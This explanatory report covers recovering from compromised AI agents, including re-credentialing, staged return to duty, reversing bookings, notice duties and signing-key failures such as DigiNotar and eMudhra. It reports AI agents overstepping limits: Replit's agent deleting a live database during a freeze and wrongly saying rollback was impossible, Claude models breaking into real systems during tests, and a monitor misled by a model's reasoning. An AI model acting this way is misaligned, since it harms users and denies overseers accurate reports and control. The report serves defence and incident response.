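If generation 4 is running when the company restores Sunday's software, the restored agent becomes generation 5, even if every file is the same. Approvals and credentials that name an earlier generation do not work for it. The ledger also enforces

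amount already spent + amount still available ≤ original grant,

so generation 5 can spend at most $1,200. The ledger activates generation 5 and disables generation 4 in a single step, so the two can never spend at the same time.

That covers an ordinary rollback. If the company revoked generation 4 because of a compromise, nothing descended from it can act, including a helper that was offline at the time. The restored agent then needs a new grant from an independent authority and approval from someone the agent's developer doesn't control. The old revocations stay in force under the new grant, so the company doesn't accidentally revive the offline helper.

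Zhu and Wang's program made the expected decision in all 32 test cases in each of two set-ups. But it did not verify digital signatures, and the method protects only actions that pass through its checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* found no benchmark for undoing an agent's changes after the permission for them has lapsed, so there is little evidence on how well other systems would do this.

### A new identity or the old one

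The company also has to decide whether the restored agent should keep its old identity. A new identity makes revocation simpler, because services can refuse the old one permanently without checking which version is calling. It also lets investigators distinguish actions before the repair from those after it. A new identity helps most if someone stole the agent's key, because any later use of the old identity is then clearly an attack.

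The agent's old identity is tied to useful history. Hotels may have approved the agent by name, and staff may need its past bookings to settle a dispute. Its record of misconduct is also worth keeping. If an airline blocked the agent for making bookings that nobody ordered, the company could rename it, leave its model and memory unchanged, and have it accepted as a newcomer. If the airline lets each new agent spend $2,000 before reviewing its conduct, the company could spend $20,000 by using ten names. The airline could prevent this by setting one limit for the whole company, though that would restrict a large company with many honest agents.

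The best solution is probably to give the rebuilt agent a new identity that is permanently linked to its old record. Zhu and Wang's model allows for a record that shows where an agent's software came from but gives the agent no authority. A company could use such a link to preserve the agent's history without restoring its permissions. The history should include the outcome of any investigation, so that a false report doesn't permanently count against a sound agent. A dishonest company could still omit the link, so services should initially set low limits for agents with no history, even though this slows down honest newcomers.

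An agent that behaved properly but had its key stolen could reasonably keep its public name, with a new key and a new internal generation number. An agent that misbehaved should return under a new identity that shows its connection to the old one.

### Returning to work in stages

Before the agent returns to live systems, staff should run it in isolation and repeat the incident. They should show it the malicious email, then start a new session and ask it to pay the hotel. The second session matters because, of the cases repaired by Wang and colleagues' selective method, more than a quarter went wrong again on a later run.

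The agent can then return in three stages. The figures below are examples for the travel company.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Test to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read calendars and fares, and propose bookings for staff to make | 300 varied proposals with no serious fault, and no false memory saved from test emails |
| Limited writes | Make up to ten refundable bookings a day, each under $300, with approved suppliers | Two weeks in which the suppliers' own records match the requests, then a drill in which every gateway successfully blocks the agent |
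| Full duty | Make normal bookings, without any permission that the incident showed it didn't need | The email test and the blocking drill again each month, with a return to read-only after any failure |

The figure of 300 comes from the earlier formula for trial calls. If the agent made a serious mistake in 1 percent of tasks, it would have a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without one. This assumes the test tasks resemble real ones. The tests would not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appeared, which is another reason to replace a suspect model.

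During the read-only stage, a compromised agent could still leak an employee's itinerary by putting it in a web search, so the gateway should allow requests only to approved services. Once limited writes begin, the agent can commit at most $3,000 a day, and the company should be able to recover most of that because the bookings are refundable.

Someone other than the agent's developer should approve each promotion. The company should also limit what the agent may save to memory until it reaches full duty. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the aggressive saving and retrieval that help agents with long tasks also give attackers more opportunities to poison memory. A restored travel-booking agent can start by saving only facts that an employee has confirmed, even if it then has to ask again about preferences such as an aisle seat.

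## Reversing the agent's actions and telling those affected

Rebuilding the travel agent does not undo what it did before the company stopped it. Suppose it booked a flight and hotel that nobody ordered, added the trip to an employee's calendar and emailed the itinerary to a client in Lisbon. Once staff have blocked any effects still pending, they have to reverse what they can and tell the people affected.

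### What staff can undo, offset or neither

| Effect | What staff can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Undo it exactly, by deleting the entry | Nothing, if nobody acted on it |
| $400 flight | Offset it, by cancelling | Nothing to pay before ten o'clock, a $60 fee afterwards |
| Two hotel nights | Offset them, by cancelling before 6 p.m. | The hotel still has the employee's passport number |
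| Emailed itinerary | Send a correction, but not recall it | The client knows the employee's travel plans |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. By that standard, few effects are exactly reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact reversal: someone must have recorded the complete earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. If the agent changed an employee's seat on a flight, for example, a log might show the old seat number, but only the airline can give the seat back.

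Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. They placed 203 above the lowest level, which covers harmless calls such as reads. They rated only 31 of these 203 exactly reversible and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These draft ratings may be too optimistic. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 as harder to reverse.

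Even an exact restoration can erase work that people have done since the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague adding a paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's paragraph. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The travel company should delete the agent's calendar entries one by one, because restoring the nine o'clock calendar would erase every meeting that staff had added since.

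### Compensating actions and their order

Cancelling the flight is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The idea comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, with compensating transactions to amend the result if the job stopped partway. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed without the original action. If staff cancel the flight at eleven, the company's records will be consistent, but the company will have lost $60.

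Staff usually undo an agent's actions in reverse order, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent booked a flight, then booked a hotel, then emailed a client about the visit, staff would correct the email, cancel the hotel and then cancel the flight. Correcting the email first stops the client from arranging meetings around a trip that will not happen. If staff cancelled the flight first and the recovery then failed, the company would still be paying for a room nobody would use, and the client would still be expecting a visitor.

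Deadlines can justify a different order. The flight is free to cancel until ten and the hotel until six in the evening, so at 9:50 staff should cancel the flight immediately. Staff may not need to cancel everything. In an example from Microsoft's guide to compensating transactions, a customer has booked three flights but cannot get a room at the chosen hotel, and offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights. If an employee needs to go to Lisbon but the agent booked the wrong day, staff should secure a seat on the right day before giving up the old one.

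Staff also need to find out which actions took effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that a booking failed, so staff should check the airline's records. They should also check that each reversal worked, because *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that reversals can fail and that blind retries create duplicates. If the connection drops while staff are refunding a customer $200, repeating the request without checking could pay the customer twice.

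Finding every affected booking is easier if the company's records link each one to the instruction or memory that led to it. *Always-On Agents* recommends such links so that staff who discover a false memory can list the effects it caused. But only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any way to roll back an agent's changes. If agents have built on one another's work, the repairs also need coordination, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. For example, the events team's agent might have added a conference speaker to the same hotel booking, and cancelling it would then leave the speaker without a room.

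### Why the agent should not run its own repairs

An agent could in theory reverse its own actions, but there is evidence that agents recover badly from half-finished work. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which agents wrote code to use simulated shopping, email and payment apps. Sometimes the code failed after making some of its changes, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to further harm, which the agent had not fixed by the end of the run in any of them. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6 percent of such cases lead to further harm, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4.

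In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something it had already done, such as placing an order. In the rest, it deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. A monitor looking for repeated calls would have caught 75 percent of the duplicates but only 41 percent of all the harm in the wider sample. Many of the agents used old models, and the rate among those from 2025 and 2026 was lower, at 14.6 percent. The agents were also trying to finish their tasks, not reverse them, so a compromised agent undoing its own bookings could have a quite different error rate.

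*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that a language model asked how to offset an earlier action can choose the wrong action or the wrong details. The company can avoid this by writing the compensating action for each tool in advance. An ordinary program can then carry it out once a person has approved the list of bookings.

### The Replit deletion

An agent can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database while its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had a freeze on changes in place. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied on Lemkin's social media posts. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

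The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The documentation referred to the development environment, so rollback might not have worked on live data, but it was worth trying. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the answer.

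If staff believe a false claim that the data can't be restored, the loss can become permanent. They may start rebuilding the database and overwrite the old data, or the provider may delete the last good backup on schedule while they work. Before rebuilding, they should stop all writes, ask the provider to keep every backup, and try a restoration on a separate copy.

A false "yes" would be just as harmful if it encouraged a company to let an agent delete things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that an agent's undo screen show which steps can be reversed and clearly mark those that cannot.

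### Deals made without notice of the revocation

The company may also owe money for bookings the agent made after losing its authority, because a counterparty acting in good faith can hold the company to any booking made before the counterparty had notice of the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. He still had to pay a trader who did not know this, because he had earlier presented the agent as authorised.

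Suppose the company revokes the travel agent's authority at 9:12 but does not tell the hotel until 11:00. If the agent makes a booking every twenty seconds and the hotel's system keeps accepting them, it would make 324 bookings in that time. At $200 each, the hotel could claim $64,800.

In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed sending notice in a form that the hotel's software can read. The company and the hotel would agree by contract that the hotel must check the agent's authority before each deal, and that a revocation sent through the system counts as notice from the time the system records it. The hotel's gateway would then refuse the agent's requests. A log would show when the company revoked the authority and when the message arrived, and the contract would set out who pays for bookings made between those times. If the message arrived at 9:14, there would be six such bookings,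 totaling $1,200.

This is a sensible approach for companies that already have contracts with each other, and it would give a court much better evidence than a phone call. But a hotel might reasonably refuse to be treated as notified from the moment of recording, because it would then bear the loss if a network fault delayed the message. The proposal also does little about people who never signed the contract, since whether an entry in a public registry counts as notice to them depends on legislation. The paper lists testing the system in practice as an open question.

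Until such systems exist, the company should contact every party the agent has dealt with as soon as it revokes the agent's authority, and it should keep proof of delivery. An automatic acknowledgement from the hotel's server would help show that the message arrived.

### Finding people who have noticed nothing

Some of the people affected will not be on any list of counterparties. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack only fictional targets in a closed environment and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access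 to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so the company counted three incidents.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24, told the affected organisations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have found out about the incidents. Sampling runs would also have been unreliable. Two of the incidents each occurred in a single run, so checking a random half of the runs would have had only about a one in four chance of finding both.

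In one case, a list of the model's intended targets would also have left out a victim. The model published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran in under an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model was not targeting and had no information about.

Reading every run in the review was not enough to find every incident, because the review left out some relevant runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a batch of sessions that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

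The company then searched about 481 million records, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. By September the company had notified everyone affected.

The fourth incident produced effects of all three kinds. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model changed account settings, collected credentials and read one person's private information. The organisation can restore the settings and replace the credentials, but nobody can undo the reading of the private information.

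Anthropic also had to correct its early explanations. In July, it said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Relying on a model's explanations can also affect a search for victims. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Investigators searching for victims should therefore examine what the agent did and ignore its explanations.

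The September account also reported that one model had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. A company that discovers an incident should send a short early notice giving the time of the incident and the systems and credentials involved, then update it as the investigation continues. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier, so that outsiders can dispute the action without access to the company's internal tools.

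### Reporting duties in the European Union

The company may also have to tell the authorities, either under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if personal data is involved, or under the separate rules in the EU's AI Act.

| Incident | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (GDPR) | The organisation that controls the data | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
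| Personal data breach with a high risk to people (GDPR) | The same organisation | The people affected, as well as the authority | Without undue delay |
| Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk (AI Act) | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | The system's provider | The national authority | Usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

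For the travel company, the GDPR matters most. Sending an employee's itinerary to the wrong person is a data breach, though booking an unwanted flight is not in itself one. If the company learned of the email at 9:10 on Tuesday, it would have 72 hours, until 9:10 on Friday, to report it, and it could add details later. The GDPR's definition also covers the loss or destruction of personal data, so a deletion like Replit's could count even if no outsider saw the records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Companies should plan for 72 hours unless that change has taken effect.

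The AI Act probably doesn't require the travel company to file a report, because booking travel is not on its list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit decisions. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses on that list. A company with a system for a listed use should confirm which date applies.

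The duty on providers of the most powerful models has applied since August 2025. Providers can help show that they comply by signing an EU code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for the initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The duty may not cover incidents like Anthropic's, because the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market.

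An organisation that an agent has broken into can have its own reporting duties. If the agent read personal data covered by the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator generally starts when the organisation becomes reasonably certain of the breach. If the organisation had not noticed the intrusion, that may be when the agent's operator tells it.

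## Recovering when an issuer, its key or its cryptography fails

Until now the company could rely on its login server, which issued the travel agent's token and could refuse to issue another. Now suppose a thief copies the server's signing key on Sunday night. The thief could be an AI agent, since AI agents took a signing key in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The airline, the hotel and the payment provider accept any token validly signed with that key, including the thief's.

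### Why revoking tokens one by one fails

If a thief has a company's signing key, revoking the forged tokens the company finds doesn't stop the thief from making more. A revocation list can contain only credentials that somebody has seen, and an ordinary laptop can sign thousands of new tokens a second. Each forged token can name any agent the company runs, or the administrator who manages the revocation list.

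Telling the airline instead to refuse every token issued after eight on Sunday evening would not stop the thief, because whoever signs a token also writes its date, and the thief can write seven o'clock. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate issuer, had itself backdated certificates to get around a ban on an old algorithm.

Tokens that are only reference numbers are safer than signed tokens, because the login server has no record of a forged one. In an emergency, a company can add a similar check to signed tokens by having services accept only those on a list of tokens the server issued. This stops a thief who has only the signing key, but not one who also controls the server and can add forgeries to the list.

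### The order of recovery

1. Stop the login server from signing anything with the old key.
2. Fix a cut-off, the last moment at which the company is sure the thief did not have the key. Accept an old token only if an independent log recorded it before then.
3. Send relying parties the new public key through a channel that the old key does not control.
4. Issue new credentials, starting with the agents whose absence does the most harm.
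5. Remove the old key from every service's list of trusted keys, and check that each service refuses a test token signed with it.

Someone other than the issuer has to run the log in the second step, or the thief may be able to edit it. The log needs to record only a fingerprint of each credential and the time it arrived. It saves more credentials from replacement when they last longer. If an issuer signs year-long certificates at a steady rate and sets the cut-off four days before the alarm, about 99 percent of the valid certificates predate the cut-off and can stay in use. Hour-long tokens from before that cut-off have already expired, so the company loses nothing by refusing them all.

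If a company's signing key is stolen, it can't safely announce the new key in a message signed with the old one, because the thief can send the same message with a different key in it. For a handful of partners, a phone call to a known number works, with someone at each end reading out the new key's fingerprint. For thousands of partners, the company needs a second key pair whose public key it gave them in advance and whose private key it has kept offline.

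Dropping the old key can wait until last only if nobody has stolen it. After a theft, the thief can forge tokens that the airline will accept until it stops trusting the key. Services where a forged token could do serious harm should drop the key at once, even though honest agents will then have to wait for new credentials.

### DigiNotar

An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in June 2011. From July 10 the intruder used its servers to create at least 531 false certificates, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it could find and did not tell the public. It missed one for Google's sites, which someone used in August to intercept Gmail users' connections. Browsers at about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran, checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate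 had been revoked. It had not, so the checks did not flag it. A user in Iran exposed the fraud in late August after Chrome displayed a warning. Chrome did so because it had a built-in list of the issuers Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

DigiNotar could not set a cut-off because the intruder had controlled the servers that held the issuance records, and Fox-IT found serial numbers that matched no known certificate. On September 1, DigiNotar changed its status server to return "revoked" for any serial number it did not recognise. This was the right idea, but it came seven weeks after the first false certificate and did not protect browsers that accepted certificates when they could not get a status response.

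Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their trusted lists at the end of August. This also broke legitimate websites, including Dutch government services. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the state's root. It dropped the exemption when the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

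The delay for Dutch users shows why it is important to have a replacement ready. The government knew that forged certificates might exist but still asked for the delay, because switching off its own services seemed worse.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group had obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted tokens signed with this key for business and government accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on the intrusion.

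The key should no longer have worked. According to the board, Microsoft rotated its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a rotation caused a large outage. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the group got the key.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed mail logs, which cost customers extra at the time, and told Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected computers, a kind of theft that revoking tokens would have stopped. Microsoft blocked the key in its web email service on June 27, only after working out that the group was making its own tokens. It finished replacing the key on June 29 and extended the block to consumer accounts on July 3.

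This was a sudden removal, but it disrupted far less than DigiNotar's. Microsoft had no legitimate reason to sign business tokens with a consumer key, so it could treat every such token as forged and needed no cut-off date. Microsoft also ran both the issuer and the main relying party, though it had less control over other companies' software. The security firm Wiz warned that applications with a stored copy of Microsoft's trusted keys could keep accepting forged tokens until they refreshed that copy.

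### Entrust and eMudhra

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large US issuer. No key had been stolen, but the company had repeatedly broken the industry's rules over several years and had not kept its promises to improve. Chrome would keep accepting certificates with a log timestamp no later than November 11, 2024 until they expired.

The cut-off used timestamps from the public Certificate Transparency logs, not the dates that Entrust wrote in its certificates, so Entrust could not evade it by backdating. Site owners had 137 days' notice. Certificates logged just before the cut-off could stay in use until December 2025, and most owners could switch issuers at a normal renewal. Mozilla and Apple chose cut-off dates later in November. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in 2025.

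A gradual removal like this doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the issuer's keys. Anyone with Entrust's keys could have created certificates and logged them at any time before November 11. Gradual removal suits an issuer whose management has lost the trust of browser makers but whose keys are still secure.

The Indian issuer eMudhra needed the opposite treatment in October 2026. Researchers discovered that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates, which it used to sign other certificates. In this type of cryptography, the private key is a whole number d and the public key is

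Q = d × G,

where G is a fixed, published point on a curve. With the P-384 curve, d should be a random number of up to 384 bits, and the standard attack needs about 2^192 steps to recover it from Q. One of eMudhra's private keys was the number four, as Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. An attacker counting up from one would find it on the fourth try.

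eMudhra (2026) published a statement on October 20. It blamed a script error that had created weak keys alongside the intended ones, and it revoked all eight intermediates and found no evidence of misuse, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. An absence of evidence is not very reassuring here, because a forger would have worked on their own computer and left nothing in eMudhra's records. Browser makers blocked the keys, and eMudhra left the global web certificate business within days.

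Kumar (2026) notes in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* that two of the eight intermediates certified software rather than websites. MK reports in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* that Cloudflare and the makers of the Go programming language had to block the certificates separately, because blocking them in browsers was not enough. Agents usually connect through a programming library instead of a browser, so an AI travel agent written in Go would have remained unprotected, despite Chrome's block, until its operator installed Go's update.

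| Case | What failed | What happened to existing credentials | Notice to their owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder used the issuer's keys | Browsers refused them all, with a short delay for some Dutch ones | Days at most |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A thief had an old signing key | Microsoft refused everything signed with it | None, and few needed it |
| Entrust, 2024 | The issuer kept breaking rules | They worked until they expired, if logged by the cut-off | 137 days |
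| eMudhra, 2026 | Anyone could calculate eight keys | Browsers refused those issued under the eight keys | Almost none |

### Dividing the power to sign

In three of these cases, whoever had one key could create credentials that relying parties fully trusted. The Update Framework (TUF) divides that power among four sets of keys, each with a different job. TUF was originally designed to protect software updates and grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010).

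| Role | What it signs | Where its keys usually are | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline, with several people | Replace all the other keys and take over |
| Targets | The fingerprint of each approved file | Often offline | Approve a malicious file, but not get it to users |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each list | Online | Nothing useful without the timestamp key |
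| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online | Hide new updates until the older lists expire |

When someone installs an update, their software checks that the timestamp is fresh and matches the snapshot, that the snapshot matches the list of approved files, and that the downloaded file has the right fingerprint. An attacker who breaks into the online server gets the timestamp and snapshot keys but still can't add a malicious file.

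Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose five people hold root keys, any three can sign, and each key has an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent,

compared with 5 percent for a single key. Requiring all five signatures would make theft rarer still, but if each holder also had a 5 percent chance of losing their key, the company would have a 23 percent chance of locking itself out of its own root. Three of five is a sensible compromise. The calculation fails if the keys share a weakness. The 2017 chip flaw that hit Estonia's identity cards also affected a popular brand of security key, so five people with the same model could have lost all five keys at once.

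To replace the root keys, the holders sign a new root list with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A user's software goes through the versions of the list in order, so a computer that has been off for a year can still catch up. If a thief takes one or two of the five keys, the other holders can remove the stolen keys without contacting any user. If the thief takes three, the framework has no remedy, and every user needs to get a new root list from outside the framework.

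### Agent registries and login servers

Sigstore, a public service for signing software, already uses TUF to distribute its own trusted keys, and three of its five root holders must sign. A variant of TUF called Uptane protects software updates for cars.

A registry of approved agents could work similarly. The list of targets would contain each agent's identifier, public key and software fingerprint, and each team could sign the entries for its own agents. A thief who took over the registry's web server could not add an agent, but could hide revocations by serving an old list, so the list needs a short expiry. If it expires daily, someone has to sign a new one each day, which is tedious when the keys are in a safe. The company could instead use the offline keys only for approvals and publish revocations in a separate list signed by an online key. A thief with the online key could wrongly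 block agents but could not add new ones.

Agent registries have no established equivalent of this proposal yet. The A2A protocol lets a publisher sign an agent card, the file that describes what an agent does and how to reach it. The signature proves little unless the reader has a trustworthy way to get the publisher's key, and A2A leaves each deployment to choose how readers get it.

Login servers are harder to protect because they sign new tokens all day, and nobody can gather three key holders for each token. The offline root can instead sign a list of the servers' current keys. If it takes 90 minutes to reach three key holders and services fetch the list every ten minutes, a thief's tokens stop working within 100 minutes of the alarm. At 50 calls a minute, that allows up to 5,000 calls for each agent the thief impersonates, so the payment provider should refuse all the company's agents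 in the meantime.

Most identity providers publish their keys at a web address, where relying parties download them, which makes routine rotation easy. But the same organisation, and often the same system, controls both the signing key and the published list, so an intruder may be able to add a key of their own. In OpenID Federation, a specification that Italy's national login system uses, a separate trust anchor certifies each provider's keys. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that its login services had begun to generate, store and automatically rotate their signing keys in dedicated hardware. That makes a repeat of Storm-0558 less likely, though an intruder who controls the server can still use the hardware to sign, as happened at DigiNotar.

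### Estonia's identity cards

An algorithm can also fail even if no key has leaked. Estonians use a chip in their national identity card to log in to public services and sign contracts. In August 2017 Czech researchers told the Estonian authorities about a flaw in the chips that affected some 750,000 cards.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them. To save time, the chips looked only for primes of the form

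p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes. This leaves far fewer candidates than a random search would. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues estimated that finding the primes behind one 2048-bit key, the size on the cards, would cost up to about $40,000 in rented computing. Cracking every card would have cost as much as $30 billion, so mass fraud was unlikely. Forging the signature of one wealthy person or one minister was affordable.

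No cut-off date could help, because an attacker needed only a card's public key, and those keys were in an open directory. Estonia closed the directory and spent two months preparing a fix. At the end of November 3, after the research had become public, it suspended the affected cards' certificates.

The cards did not need replacing, which saved months. Their chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect, and owners could have their card create one at home or at a police service point. Demand was high at first, so the authorities gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors. By the end of March 2018, people had updated nearly 500,000 cards. The authorities then revoked the remaining old certificates, most of which belonged to people who seldom used the card online.

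### How long a mass reissue takes

If an issuer has N credentials to replace and can replace c a day, the work takes

T = N / c.

At 10,000 a day, updating 750,000 cards takes 75 days, and updating a priority group of 35,000 takes three and a half. Estonia averaged closer to 3,200 a day over about five months. At that rate, all 750,000 would have taken almost eight months. The average mostly reflects when owners chose to update, which adding servers does not change.

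An agent's software can request its own new credential, so most replacements should go quickly, but the total recovery time depends on the credentials that staff must help replace. Suppose an identity provider has 1.2 million agent credentials and can replace 400,000 a day automatically, but 5 percent belong to customers whose software can't renew by itself. The automatic replacements take just under three days. If staff can help 500 of the other customers' agents a day, those 60,000 take 120 days. Doubling the automatic capacity would finish the automatic replacements about a day and a half sooner but wouldn't shorten the 120 days. Automating half of the 60,000 beforehand would shorten the recovery by two months.

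Before reissuing a credential, the issuer also has to establish who is asking for it. If an agent proves its identity with its old key, an attacker who can calculate that key can collect the new credential first. Once a weakness is found in the algorithm, the issuer needs other evidence, such as a request from the company's administrator or a check of the machine the agent runs on. The issuer also has to reach the owners, which DigiCert was slow to do, so the contact list is worth testing in advance.

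### The December 2026 findings

A similar problem arose for much of the internet in December 2026, but no one said publicly which algorithms were at fault. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and were withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that NIST selected to resist future quantum computers.

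These findings are easy to confuse with two sets of results that Anthropic published earlier in the year.

| Finding | Public since | What it concerns | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview | July 28 | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a shortened form of the AES cipher | None |
| Papers on lattice cryptography | November 30 | The mathematics behind the post-quantum standards | None, according to outside cryptographers |
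| Undisclosed weaknesses | December 2 | Some algorithms that systems use today | No immediate threat, according to officials |

The July results come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The joint statement says that the lattice papers and the undisclosed findings are unrelated. This distinction matters most, because a reader who confuses the two might conclude that the replacement algorithms are the broken ones.

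On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a statement the same day with two other federal bodies, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, later issued a statement backing faster migration, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to reports collected in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

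On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It did not name any affected algorithm. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the assessment appears to cover only the published lattice work.

### What outsiders have inferred

Most outside attention has focused on 256-bit elliptic curves, especially P-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains the reasoning. By the usual estimates, P-256 is about as strong as 3072-bit RSA and stronger than 2048-bit RSA. Yet the NSA told operators to look for P-256 while allowing 2048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it, which makes sense if somebody has found an attack on the curve.

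Garrett also offers an innocent explanation, that the NSA may know of old systems that can handle only 2048-bit RSA but of none that need P-256. But on December 3, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate issuers that sign with P-256 keys, but not those that sign with 2048-bit RSA. This persuaded Hurst, who founded Google's own certificate issuer and had at first read the NSA's list more cautiously. The inference is strong, though neither the companies nor the government has confirmed it, and nobody outside them knows whether an attack would cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

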